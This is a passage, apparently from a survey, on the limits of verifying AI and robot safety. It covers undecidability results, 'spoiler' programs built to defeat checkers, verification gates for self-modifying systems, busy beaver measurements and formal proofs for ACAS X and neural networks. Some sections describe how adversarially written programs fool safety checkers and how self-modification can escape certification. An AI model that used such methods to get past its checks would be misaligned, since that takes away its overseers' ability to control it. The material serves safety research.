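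The spoiler needs extra steps to run the checker inside itself. If it needs ten steps for each step of the checker and T is a billion, the checker must take about 100 million steps. In general, on an ordinary model of a computer, the checker must take at least T/c steps, where c is a fixed number that depends on the checker. The spoiler's text is still short, because apart from a fixed part it only has to contain T, and a trillion takes just 40 bits to write. An always-correct checker therefore cannot be fast on every short program.

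Pérez-Acle also tested this on eight checkers, building a spoiler for each at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the spoiler for the whole time limit was right every time. One that ran it for half the limit gave its verdict one step after the halfway point, and the spoiler performed the forbidden action two steps later. This checker was wrong at every time limit, as were the other six, including one that searched the code for the forbidden command.

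As with the halting problem, every checker fails on some program, though which program depends on the checker. A fast checker can stay sound by rejecting any program it cannot analyze in time. Finding out how often it would have to reject ordinary programs requires measurement.

A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can do no damage. Running a program in a sandbox for T steps and blocking the forbidden action if the program attempts it takes about T steps. Pérez-Acle's theorem implies that, in the worst case, no always-correct check of the code can be faster than this by more than a constant factor.

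A single sandbox run is a weaker test for a robot, because the robot's behaviour depends on what its sensors detect. Even if each sensor reading had only two possible values, a thousand readings could arrive in 2^1000, or about 10^301, different sequences. A checker that tried them one at a time could not finish in any practical amount of time. Blocking the forbidden action while the robot is working takes much less computation, because the blocking device only has to handle the readings that actually arrive. The circuit that cuts the power to a speeding robot works this way.

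It is also unclear whether the programmer could always supply a short proof with the code. Pérez-Acle points out that if every program had a short, quickly checked proof that it complies or that it doesn't, then every problem solvable in exponential time would belong to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checked proofs. Nobody has ruled this out, but most computer scientists doubt it.

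### Programs with limited memory

A time limit changes the rule, because the robot may still accelerate after step T. A memory limit can make the original rule decidable without changing it. A program with m bits of memory, including the bits that store its place in the code, has at most 2^m configurations. If it takes no sensor input and has not accelerated after 2^m steps, it has repeated a configuration and will therefore never accelerate.

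Pérez-Acle concludes that a finite check can still be infeasible, since by the theorem a checker that is always right for T = 2^m needs on the order of 2^m steps on some program. This argument does not fully cover programs limited to m bits of memory. The spoiler for that time limit has a short text, but it also has to run the whole checker, and the proof does not show that it can do so in m bits. A faster method might therefore exist for the programs that do fit. Few computer scientists expect one, because predicting whether a program with limited memory will ever take a forbidden action is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class that also contains the general problem of motion planning. But nobody has proved that such problems need exponential time.

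Pérez-Acle's other result about memory, which has no such gap, is that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must itself use nearly m bits or more. If it used much less, a spoiler that ran it would fit in m bits, and the checker would be wrong about that spoiler. So a robot cannot reserve a small part of its memory for a perfect checker of every program that might fill the rest.

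For programs without sensor input, a checker needs roughly twice the memory of the program under test. It keeps a copy of the program's m bits and a counter of about m bits to record how many steps the program has run. For the machine with 300 squares, the counter needs 312 bits. The obstacle is time, because a robot's computer with 8 gigabytes of memory has so many configurations that writing the number down would take about 19 billion digits.

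### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building systems for which such checks are at least possible. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves as intended. They would instead start from a finite set of components and operations proven to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that have the property by construction, so nobody has to test an arbitrary program for it afterwards.

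Designers can build systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network, for example, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and applies a simple function. Every layer finishes, so the network does too. If the input has L bits, a checker could run the network on all 2^L inputs and examine every output. For a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels at 8 bits per pixel, that would take about 10^2466 runs. Melo and colleagues call this problem decidable but intractable, and they point to methods that divide the inputs into regions where the network behaves simply, so that a checker can handle a whole region at once.

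Another proposal is to filter the network's outputs, which avoids having to predict its behaviour. A separate program, the judge, receives each input with the network's output and checks whether the output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system replaces it with a default output that the judge accepts. For a delivery robot, the output might be a command to the motors and the default might be to brake. The filtered system never sends a command that the judge rejects, however badly the network performs. The network must halt, because otherwise the judge has no output to check.

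Like any fallback, the filter needs an acceptable default for every situation. The judge must also be correct, which halting does not ensure, and Melo and colleagues regard writing such a judge as the main practical difficulty. A judge that examines one command at a time may approve a thousand moves that are each harmless but together leave the robot with a flat battery in the middle of a road.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that loops can undo the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers stop it after a fixed number of pieces. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly until a job is finished may still run forever, even though each call ends. A counter for the whole agent prevents this by forcing it, after a fixed number of steps, into a final state that no input can move it out of.

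Melo and colleagues also propose giving the system an incentive to stop, by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with time and eventually exceeds any reward. This is less reliable than a counter because it works only if the system maximises its reward and can identify stopping as the best choice. A checker would have to establish that both conditions hold.

A delivery robot is supposed to keep working, so halting makes more sense as a requirement on each delivery than on its whole period of operation. If the robot returns to the same starting state after every delivery, a proof for one delivery from that state covers them all. But then it cannot keep a record that the lift was out of order yesterday. A robot that stores such information starts each delivery in a different state, and the proof has to cover all those states.

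Melo and colleagues want the limit on steps to be small enough to be practical. They contrast 2^80 steps with 2^1,000,000, the number of configurations of a million-bit memory. A supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second could carry out 2^80 in two weeks, while 2^1,000,000 has 301,030 digits. They suggest that a system should have only about 32 final states, so that specialists can examine each one.

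Guaranteed halting does not make a system safe. Melo and colleagues note this, and add that the same method can build a system that provably misbehaves. A robot that drives into a wall and switches itself off has halted. Halting also doesn't mean that the robot has done its job, since a counter can end a delivery halfway up the stairs. Pérez-Acle proves, by a reduction from the halting problem, that if inputs can be of any length, it is still undecidable whether a program that always halts ever returns 1. Guaranteed halting does provide an output to judge, and if there are finitely many inputs, an algorithm can decide whether the program ever returns 1.

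### All finite machines and one finite machine

One reply to this approach is that finiteness only moves the undecidability somewhere else. This reply relies on a theorem about finite structures that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a building's rooms and the doors that connect them. An algorithm can decide whether a statement in the basic language of logic, such as "every room has a door to another room", is true of a given building by going through the rooms. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such statement, whether it is true in all finite structures.

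The proof uses the fact that a halting run of a Turing machine is a finite object, a table that gives the contents of the tape at every step. For any machine T, one can write a statement that is true only in structures that contain a complete record of T halting. This statement is false in every finite structure exactly when T never halts, so deciding whether such statements are false in every finite structure would solve the halting problem.

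According to the reply, nobody can certify safety for every possible finite configuration of hardware and surroundings, even if each one is easy to settle in principle. This is right as a claim about a general method, but it adds nothing about one given robot, whose memory has a known size. Pérez-Acle describes a similar case. For every number k, there is a finite table that correctly labels each program of up to k bits as safe or unsafe, but no algorithm can produce all of these tables from k. The lack of such an algorithm does not make any single table wrong or any single program impossible to judge.

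Trakhtenbrot's theorem does matter if a manufacturer wants one guarantee for every building, however large, just as it mattered for the robots on rings of every size. The manufacturer could limit the guarantee to buildings with at most 1,000 rooms, which makes the question decidable again, though perhaps infeasible to answer. It could also look for a single proof that covers all buildings. Such proofs exist for many statements. For instance, it takes only a line or two to prove that every finite collection of parcels contains one that no other parcel outweighs.

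### Robots that rewrite their own programs

A more ambitious argument concerns systems that modify themselves. Suppose a fixed procedure turns each version of a program into the next. Under some technical conditions, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the procedure leaves the program's safety unchanged. According to this argument, nobody can certify in advance that a safe program will still be safe after its next change, and only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. General intelligence, on this view, requires unrestricted self-modification, so only narrow systems can be permanently certified.

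The conclusion does not follow from the theorem. Suppose "safe" means that a program answers every request, and the procedure produces a new version that answers at most the first request. Every new version is then unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the change will make it unsafe. Whether the change alters an arbitrary program's safety is still undecidable, but only because it is undecidable whether the present version answers every request.

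In other cases the change is unpredictable. A harmless program could keep the robot still for a minute and then replace itself with the delivery robot's program, which simulates a Turing machine and starts speeding if the machine halts. No algorithm can predict the outcome of every such replacement. But a robot can keep running its old program while a verifier examines the new one, and switch only if the verifier approves.

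Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, has a rule of this kind. *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, explains that the machine searches for proofs and rewrites its software only when it has proved that the rewrite will increase its utility, a numerical measure of how well it meets its goal. According to *Goedel Machines*, it may also change its goal, but only if the new goal is provably better by the standard of the old one. A proof of higher utility establishes safety only if the designers have included safety in the utility.

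Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, gives a simpler gate that can accept endlessly many changes without ever accepting an unsafe one. It starts with a controller that engineers have verified on a fixed list of trips. Let m be the closest the robot comes to any obstacle on those trips, and let L be a limit on how far its path can shift for each unit of change in the controller's parameters. The gate accepts a new controller if it differs from the original by less than

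```
r = m / L
```

If the margin is half a metre and the path shifts by at most 10 metres per unit, r is 0.05. Any controller within distance r shifts the path by less than half a metre, so the robot still misses every obstacle. The check takes one short calculation and no simulation.

In a test on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens defined "safe" as predicting text not much worse than before. All 50 changes inside the permitted distance were safe, although L was an estimate and not a proven limit. Only 8 of 100 changes outside it were unsafe, so the gate would have blocked many good changes. A gate that relies on a statistical classifier may have to block far more. In one of Scrivens's models, a classifier that lets through only one in a million bad changes could accept at most about 87 in a million good ones.

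The number of accepted changes is a poor measure of improvement, however. Every controller that Scrivens's simple gate accepts is close to the original, so after a million changes the robot may still do much the same as on the first day. To move further from the original, engineers have to verify a new starting point. The guarantee also covers only the listed trips, so although it shows that a robot can stay certified through endless modification, it doesn't show that this would hold if the robot kept doing more.

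Repeated verification has been practical for at least one system that kept gaining abilities. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software for running AI agents. An automated checker examines every case in a bounded model of the software to confirm that no action can bypass the safety controls. Six further releases added features including memory and a self-improvement loop, and the core guarantee held at every release. The developers also gave the checker deliberately broken models to confirm that it could reject them. Because the proof is about the model, they separately compared the model with records of what the software did.

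Robots can do hard tasks without unlimited self-modification. Turing's universal machine can run even a program that rewrites itself, although the machine's own table of rules never changes. A delivery robot can learn a new building by updating its map, and learn to open an unfamiliar door by adjusting the network that moves its arm, while the code that limits its speed stays the same. Some new skills, such as carrying hot soup through a crowded ward, need a new safety proof. If the verifier cannot find one in time, the robot keeps its old program and a person has to do the task.

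## Measurements of how often programs are hard to decide

If a robot's verifier often runs out of time, a person will often have to step in. How often this happens depends on how common it is for programs to be hard to decide, which the theorems do not establish. Researchers have tried to measure this in random programs, very small Turing machines and software written by people. Their results differ widely, mostly because they studied different kinds of programs.

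### Testing random programs

Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. They were written for a simple machine with a few registers that each hold a whole number. An instruction can load or copy a number, add or subtract one, compare a register with a constant, jump to another line, publish a value, return an answer or perform a forbidden action. The test runs a program for a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 4,096, and permits it if the forbidden action has not occurred by then.

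Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. At every program length, the median unsafe program broke the rule by step 6, and the slowest one in the sample took 123 steps. Among programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test permitted 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

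The 8-step test made no such errors on programs with 4 instructions, and its error rate rose steadily with program length. A test long enough for programs of 24 instructions may therefore be too short for programs of 240. No fixed-length test is long enough for every program, since a few lines of code can count down from a million and perform the forbidden action at step 2,000,003.

Pérez-Acle determined the true answers only from conclusive evidence, such as a program halting, returning to an earlier configuration or containing no forbidden instruction. The error rates exclude programs that this evidence could not settle, which would include any really hard programs in the sample. The rates therefore describe programs that are fairly easy to judge.

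Longer tests still wrongly reject some compliant programs when the rule concerns a secret, such as whether the customer's burglar alarm is on. The test compares the public logs of two runs, one with the alarm on and one with it off. With tests of 64 steps or more, between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs failed, depending on program length. A test of 1,024 steps wrongly rejected 5,433 programs, and a test of 4,096 steps wrongly rejected 5,434.

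All of these programs publish the same endless, repeating sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. When the test stops, one log may have 500 entries and the other 300, so the logs differ even though every missing entry would appear later. Comparing only the first 300 entries would accept these programs, but it would also accept a program that reveals the secret by permanently ceasing to publish in one run. The test made no errors on the 305,340 compliant programs that halted in both runs.

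In a separate experiment, Pérez-Acle measured how many programs sound checkers leave unapproved, using all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions. The checkers certified 98.2% for safety. For secrecy, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known.

A cruder rule rejects more safe systems. Pérez-Acle applied one to small systems with a fixed number of states, admitting a system only if the forbidden action occurred nowhere in it. This rule admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. All these systems could be checked exactly, so the rule rejected safe systems because it was crude, not because of undecidability.

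### Programs written to defeat a checker

The results are very different for programs written by somebody who knows how the checker works. As the last section described, Pérez-Acle built spoilers a few hundred characters long that defeated seven of eight checkers at every time limit. The eighth checker, which runs a program for the whole time limit, was right about all of its spoilers and about 40 ordinary test cases.

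Pérez-Acle also tried out the proof that every sound rulebook omits some safe program on four simple checkers, building for each one a program it should fail to approve. One checker approves a program only if the forbidden command appears solely in code that never runs. No checker approved the program built for it, and none of the four programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps. Each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

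Another of Pérez-Acle's test programs performs the forbidden action only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. It passed every test up to a million steps, having checked every even number up to 2,000,004. A similar program for the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty is "adversarial, not typical". Spoilers are therefore a concern mainly for robots that run software from strangers.

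"Typical" here means typical of random sequences of instructions. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that drawing programs differently would give different rates, and the mathematical results on random programs show how large the effect can be.

### Deciding almost all Turing machines

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proved that a simple algorithm decides halting for almost all Turing machines whose tape has a left edge and is endless to the right. The share of machines it decides approaches 100% as the number of states grows. A machine that moves left from the first square falls off the tape, which ends its computation but does not officially count as halting.

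The algorithm runs a machine with n states for at most n steps. It gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off the end of its tape before repeating a state. Each time a random machine enters a new state, it is equally likely to move left or right, because its earlier steps don't determine what it does in that state. Until a state recurs, the machine therefore follows a random walk that starts at the end of the tape. Such a walk eventually falls off with probability 1, so a machine with enough states will probably fall off before any state recurs.

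Nearly all of these machines are easy to decide because they fall off the tape before they can compute anything interesting, half of them at the first step. The share of machines the algorithm can decide also approaches 100% slowly as the number of states grows. If we treat each machine as a random walk until a state recurs, the algorithm leaves about 15% of machines undecided at 1,000 states, and this falls to 1% only at about 45 million states.

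The proof does not work for a tape that is endless in both directions, because the machine's head has no edge to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the design "unsatisfactory". For machines with two-way tapes, they could show only that the roughly 13.5% with no instruction leading to the halting state are easy to decide. They left open whether an algorithm could decide most of the others.

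Similar problems arise with ordinary programming languages. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that if we count every text as a C++ program, even those with errors that stop them running, almost every program is trivial. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) defines a problem as "almost decidable" if an algorithm can handle it on a set that includes nearly all whole numbers. But Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that one can recode any problem, without changing what an algorithm needs to solve it, so that its "yes" cases have any chosen density among the whole numbers. Such a percentage can therefore depend more on the coding than on the difficulty of the problem.

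### Programs that have already run for a long time

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), Calude and Stay tried to make precise the suspicion that a program still running after a long time will never stop. They considered a random program of N bits and a random running time. No probability distribution gives every whole number the same chance, so they assumed one in which long times are rare. They could then compute a time after which the probability of halting is below any chosen limit, such as one in a million.

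This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, because if long running times are improbable, then halting after a long time is improbable too, whatever the programs do. An observer would rather know what fraction of the programs still running will eventually halt. Calude and Stay calculate this for a toy machine with eight programs, of which two halt at step 1, four halt between steps 8 and 16, and two never halt. After five steps, six programs are still running and four of them will halt, so the fraction is two thirds. Doing this for programs of every length would require knowing how long the slowest halting program of each length takes, which no algorithm can compute.

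Their other argument does not assume a distribution. If an N-bit program halts, it is a short description of its own running time, because one can run it and count the steps. Few large numbers have such short descriptions, so beyond roughly 2^(2N) steps, the times when an N-bit program could stop are very thinly spread. But a program has to stop at only one of these times, so their sparseness does not make a late stop unlikely for any particular program.

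The threshold is also far too large to reach in practice. Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and for that length the threshold exceeds 10^2,000 steps. They add that the result depends on the machine, since someone could design a machine on which a single bit starts the whole search. The share of programs that halt also depends on the machine. As programs get longer, this share approaches zero on universal machines where no valid program is the beginning of another, but not on ordinary universal machines.

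### Small machines, one at a time

Busy beaver research avoids the problem of sampling by considering every machine of a given size. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but it took until 2024 to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. The proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* uses the proof checker Coq. According to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter on this research, Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, except for the parts about two machines. Those parts followed within two weeks.

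The six-state case is much harder, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed its value as unsolved in late November 2026. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The notation 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below it. The result is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains that nobody could physically write such a number in standard notation. No physical computer could simulate this machine step by step until it halts, although its table has only twelve entries.

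Volunteers keep a list of the six-state machines that nobody has settled, treating equivalent machines as one. BusyBeaverWiki gives the counts up to March 2026, and the August and September issues of its newsletter give the later ones:

| Date | Unsettled six-state machines |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | 1,618 |
| 30 December 2025 | 1,326 |
| 25 March 2026 | 1,161 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |

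There are about 2 × 10^17 possible six-state tables, so the unsettled ones are a tiny fraction, even though each machine on the list stands for many tables. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers. According to the August issue (2026), a contributor called prurq simulated four of the listed machines until they halted.

The best-known machine on the list is Antihydra, whose strange behaviour a contributor called mxdys reported in June 2024, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* records. bbchallenge, the online collaboration that settled the fifth value, describes what the machine does with a sequence of numbers. It starts at 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. The machine halts if the odd numbers ever come to more than twice the even ones:

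```
a = 8
balance = 0
repeat until balance = -1:
    if a is even: balance = balance + 2
    otherwise:    balance = balance - 1
    a = a + (half of a, rounded down)
```

After the nine numbers above, the balance is 12. If each later number were equally likely to be odd or even, the balance would rise by an average of half a point per number, and the chance that it would ever fall to −1 would be about 1 in 520. After a million numbers, the balance would probably be near 500,000, and the chance would be below 1 in 10^100,000. But the sequence is not random, and turning this estimate into a proof requires solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about a similar sequence. Busy beaver researchers jokingly call such a machine "probviously" non-halting. In February 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026) reported that researchers had used such estimates to classify all but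 one of the known Collatz-like six-state machines as likely halting or likely non-halting.

Researchers found Antihydra while going through all the small machines. Nobody designed it to be difficult, which counts against the view that hard cases are only abstruse constructions. But it does nothing an engineer would want, and an engineer could replace it with a program that simply runs forever.

The machines tied to the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, are hard to decide by design. BusyBeaverWiki's September issue mentions a new one with only 120 states. The preprint describing it appeared on 23 September 2026, two months before the proof of the hypothesis showed that it never halts. The machine's table has 240 entries, while an attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will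 Change Everything*.

### Checkers for software that people wrote

Programmers usually expect their loops to end, and they can often explain why. A checker can look for the same explanation. For example, a loop that loads parcels into a van ends because the number of parcels left is a whole number that falls with every pass and cannot drop below zero.

Microsoft's Terminator, which Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko described in 2006, searches for such quantities automatically. It picks a quantity and looks for a sequence of passes through the loop in which that quantity does not fall. If it finds one, it adds another quantity to cover that sequence and searches again. The loop must end if, over every sequence of passes, at least one of finitely many quantities falls. Terminator could handle pieces of code more than 20,000 lines long from Windows drivers, the software through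 which the operating system controls devices such as printers. On some programs, its search ends without an answer.

Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks whether drivers obey the operating system's rules, such as never releasing a lock they do not hold. It replaces the driver with a simpler program that tracks only a few facts, and searches every path through that program for a violation. If it finds a violation that could not happen in the real driver, it adds a fact that rules it out and searches again. This can go on forever, so the tool has a time limit. In 2010 Thomas Ball and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a new version had cut the rate of false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for an older class of Windows drivers. For a newer class, the rate was under 0.05%.

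The difference between the two classes of driver suggests that the rate depends on how people write the software as well as on the checker. Microsoft designed the newer class so that a shared framework handled much of the complicated work that each older driver had to do itself.

Researchers compare checkers in annual contests such as the Competition on Software Verification, which began in 2012 and limits each checker's time and memory for each program. A checker has traditionally earned two points for correctly approving a program, one for correctly reporting a fault and none for answering "unknown". It has lost 32 points for approving a faulty program and 16 for a false alarm. Under these rules, a verdict raises the expected score only if it has at least a 94% chance of being right. The scoring therefore rewards leaving doubtful programs unapproved, as a cautious robot maker would want.

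The Termination Competition, which dates from 2004, also accepts "maybe" as an answer from a tool. In some categories, a tool must supply a proof that a separate program can check, so a mistake in the tool does not lead to a wrong verdict.

Verification contests favour programs that somebody already understands, because organisers need to know the right answer to score a checker. This rules out programs like Antihydra. Organisers also choose many programs because they are difficult for current tools, which raises the share of unsolved cases. The success rate in a contest is therefore not an estimate of the rate for software in general.

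### What the rates leave out about a robot

Most random programs are easy to decide because they break down or start repeating themselves almost immediately, which no useful program does. A robot's software has to keep working for months, so its faults can stay hidden much longer. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the Boeing 787's generator control units would shut down after 248 days of continuous power, because a software counter would overflow. A test of 128 steps catches every unsafe program in Pérez-Acle's sample, but a 200-day test would have missed this fault. Someone reading the code could have found it in minutes by noticing how large the counter could get.

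Device driver code is a better comparison, since people write it for a purpose and it reacts to outside events. But a driver's rules concern locks and requests, which the program can represent exactly. A delivery robot has to keep away from cyclists, but its software has only sensor readings to work from. The robot can therefore mistake a cyclist for a signpost even when a checker is right about every line of the program. Experience with hand-written loops is also a poor guide to how easily a checker can analyse software that uses a neural network to interpret camera images.

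The controllers that a checker leaves undecided may all work perfectly, so their share of programs does not measure how often robots fail. A sound checker's approval of a particular controller holds regardless of how many others it would leave undecided. Engineers have obtained such approvals for some real robots, on stated assumptions about how the machines and their surroundings behave.

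## Proofs of safety for real systems, and where they stop holding

A safety proof for a physical machine shows that the machine meets a stated requirement as long as its hardware, sensors and surroundings behave as the environment model describes. Engineers have produced such proofs for aircraft, neural networks, walking robots and cars, and researchers have later examined several of the proved systems for faults. The faults they found were mostly in the model, the specification or unproved code next to the proved part, and had little to do with undecidability.

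### Collision warnings for airliners

Large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the new system's developers to find out when its advice is provably safe (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

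ACAS X looks up its advice in a huge table. The designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and a computer then filled in the table to make collisions improbable and, with lower priority, to disturb pilots as little as possible. The designers did not write the advice as a set of rules that could be proved correct. No table can prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid one. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out which advice is safe in which positions, and compared the results with the table's advice.

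They count two aircraft as colliding if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft, the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to follow ordinary advice within five seconds, accelerating up or down at a quarter of gravity or more.

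Suppose that both aircraft are flying level at the same height and approaching each other at 800 feet per second. The system advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. A pilot who reacts at once, with the minimum acceleration, reaches that rate in about three seconds. From then on, the aircraft's gain in height after t seconds is

```
25 · t − 39 feet
```

The gain reaches 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds, when the aircraft are about 4,440 feet closer together. The advice is safe if they start more than about 4,940 feet apart, because the pilot will be high enough before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the model also allows the pilot's aircraft to accelerate the wrong way at up to a third of gravity during the delay. The starting distance needed then grows to about 14,150 feet.

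Jeannin and colleagues derived such a safe region for every kind of advice, using symbols in place of numbers. They then proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions. If every piece of advice is safe when the pilot receives it, the aircraft never collide, however often the advice changes. Safety questions about such systems are undecidable in general, but here people supplied the safe region and the software only had to check the argument.

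They wrote the region in two ways. One version covers every future moment of the flight, which suits the proof, and the other is a short list of algebraic inequalities, which suits a computer testing billions of cases. They used KeYmaera to prove that the two are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) has since used this pair to demonstrate a way to carry a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

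The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table. With a three-second delay, 97.7% of the points passed, including those where no available advice was provably safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice was outside the safe region even though other advice would have been inside it. These percentages count grid points rather than flights, and the grid is finer where aircraft are close together, so dangerous positions are overrepresented.

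In one of these cases, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. The aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If the pilot kept climbing, they would swap heights after 12 seconds and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the intruder descends to almost the same height, and they pass 67 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers began to improve.

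Another case comes much closer to being safe. The intruder is 1,000 feet above and 150 feet away horizontally, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The table gives no advice. If the pilot climbs during the next second, even an immediate order to descend comes too late. The aircraft pass 484 feet apart horizontally and 99.84 feet apart vertically, when a vertical separation of 100 feet would have counted as safe.

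An aircraft outside the safe region may still avoid a collision, because the model assumes that the pilot follows one piece of advice for ever, whereas the real system might strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to cover such later advice. A point inside the region is safe only if the intruder flies straight. The comparison also left out positions between the grid points and the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

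*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the assumption about the intruder by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. It proves that, under certain conditions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The improvement came from a better model of the other aircraft. Undecidability was never an obstacle, because each grid point took only a little arithmetic.

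### Neural networks that give the advice

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, advises turns. Its designers compressed a table of about two gigabytes into 45 small neural networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University presented Reluplex, a program that can prove properties of such networks. One of the ten properties they checked was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

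Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, in which case the neuron is on. Otherwise it outputs 0 and is off. Once we know which neurons are on for a given input, the outputs are linear formulas that standard methods can check. A network of 300 neurons has at most 2^300 patterns of on and off, so the question is decidable, though nobody could try every pattern. Katz and colleagues proved that the question is NP-complete, which makes it unlikely that any method is fast on every network.

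Verifiers avoid checking most of the on/off patterns by calculating ranges. Suppose a neuron receives the sum 2x − y + 1, and the property concerns only values of x from 0 to 1 and of y from 0 to 0.5. The sum then lies between 0.5 and 3, so the neuron is always on and the verifier can ignore the case where it is off. If the range includes both positive and negative sums, the verifier may split the problem into two smaller ones.

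The original checks of ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same 186 checks are now a routine part of an annual contest, which allows 116 seconds for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026, up from eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main part of the 2026 contest, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

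The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is, because some problems about this network let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary slightly.

One test ran the verification tool α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The tool settled 95% of them, showing the property to be either true or false, and ran out of time on the rest, although the designers had trained these networks to be easy to verify. The unsettled share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. The best-certified network classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, but the tool could certify only 66.0% as both correct and stable under tiny changes to the pixels.

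The properties proved are often modest. In one group of problems in the contest, verifiers check whether a network still recognises an object when a robot's indoor camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot at walking pace covers that distance in less than ten microseconds. Nobody has a formula for "this picture contains a cyclist", so verifiers prove that the network's answer stays the same for pictures close to one that a person has labelled. The guarantee doesn't cover pictures unlike any of the labelled ones.

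In another group of problems, a neural network steadies a drone. To make these problems tractable, their designers also replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it. A proof therefore covers the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

For collision avoidance, engineers can state a more useful property by combining networks with safe regions like those for ACAS X. Researchers trained networks on a simplified collision-avoidance policy, checked them this way, and found thousands of situations where the networks' advice was unsafe.

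The tools can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and a new, unfinished tool gave 955. Many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a verdict close to the boundary can depend on the rounding. In the long term, the organisers plan to require each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

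### Keeping a robot inside a safe set

A barrier function lets engineers guarantee a robot's safety without analysing the program that chooses its movements. It is a quantity h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The robot's controller may do anything as long as h obeys this inequality:

```
dh/dt ≥ −α · h
```

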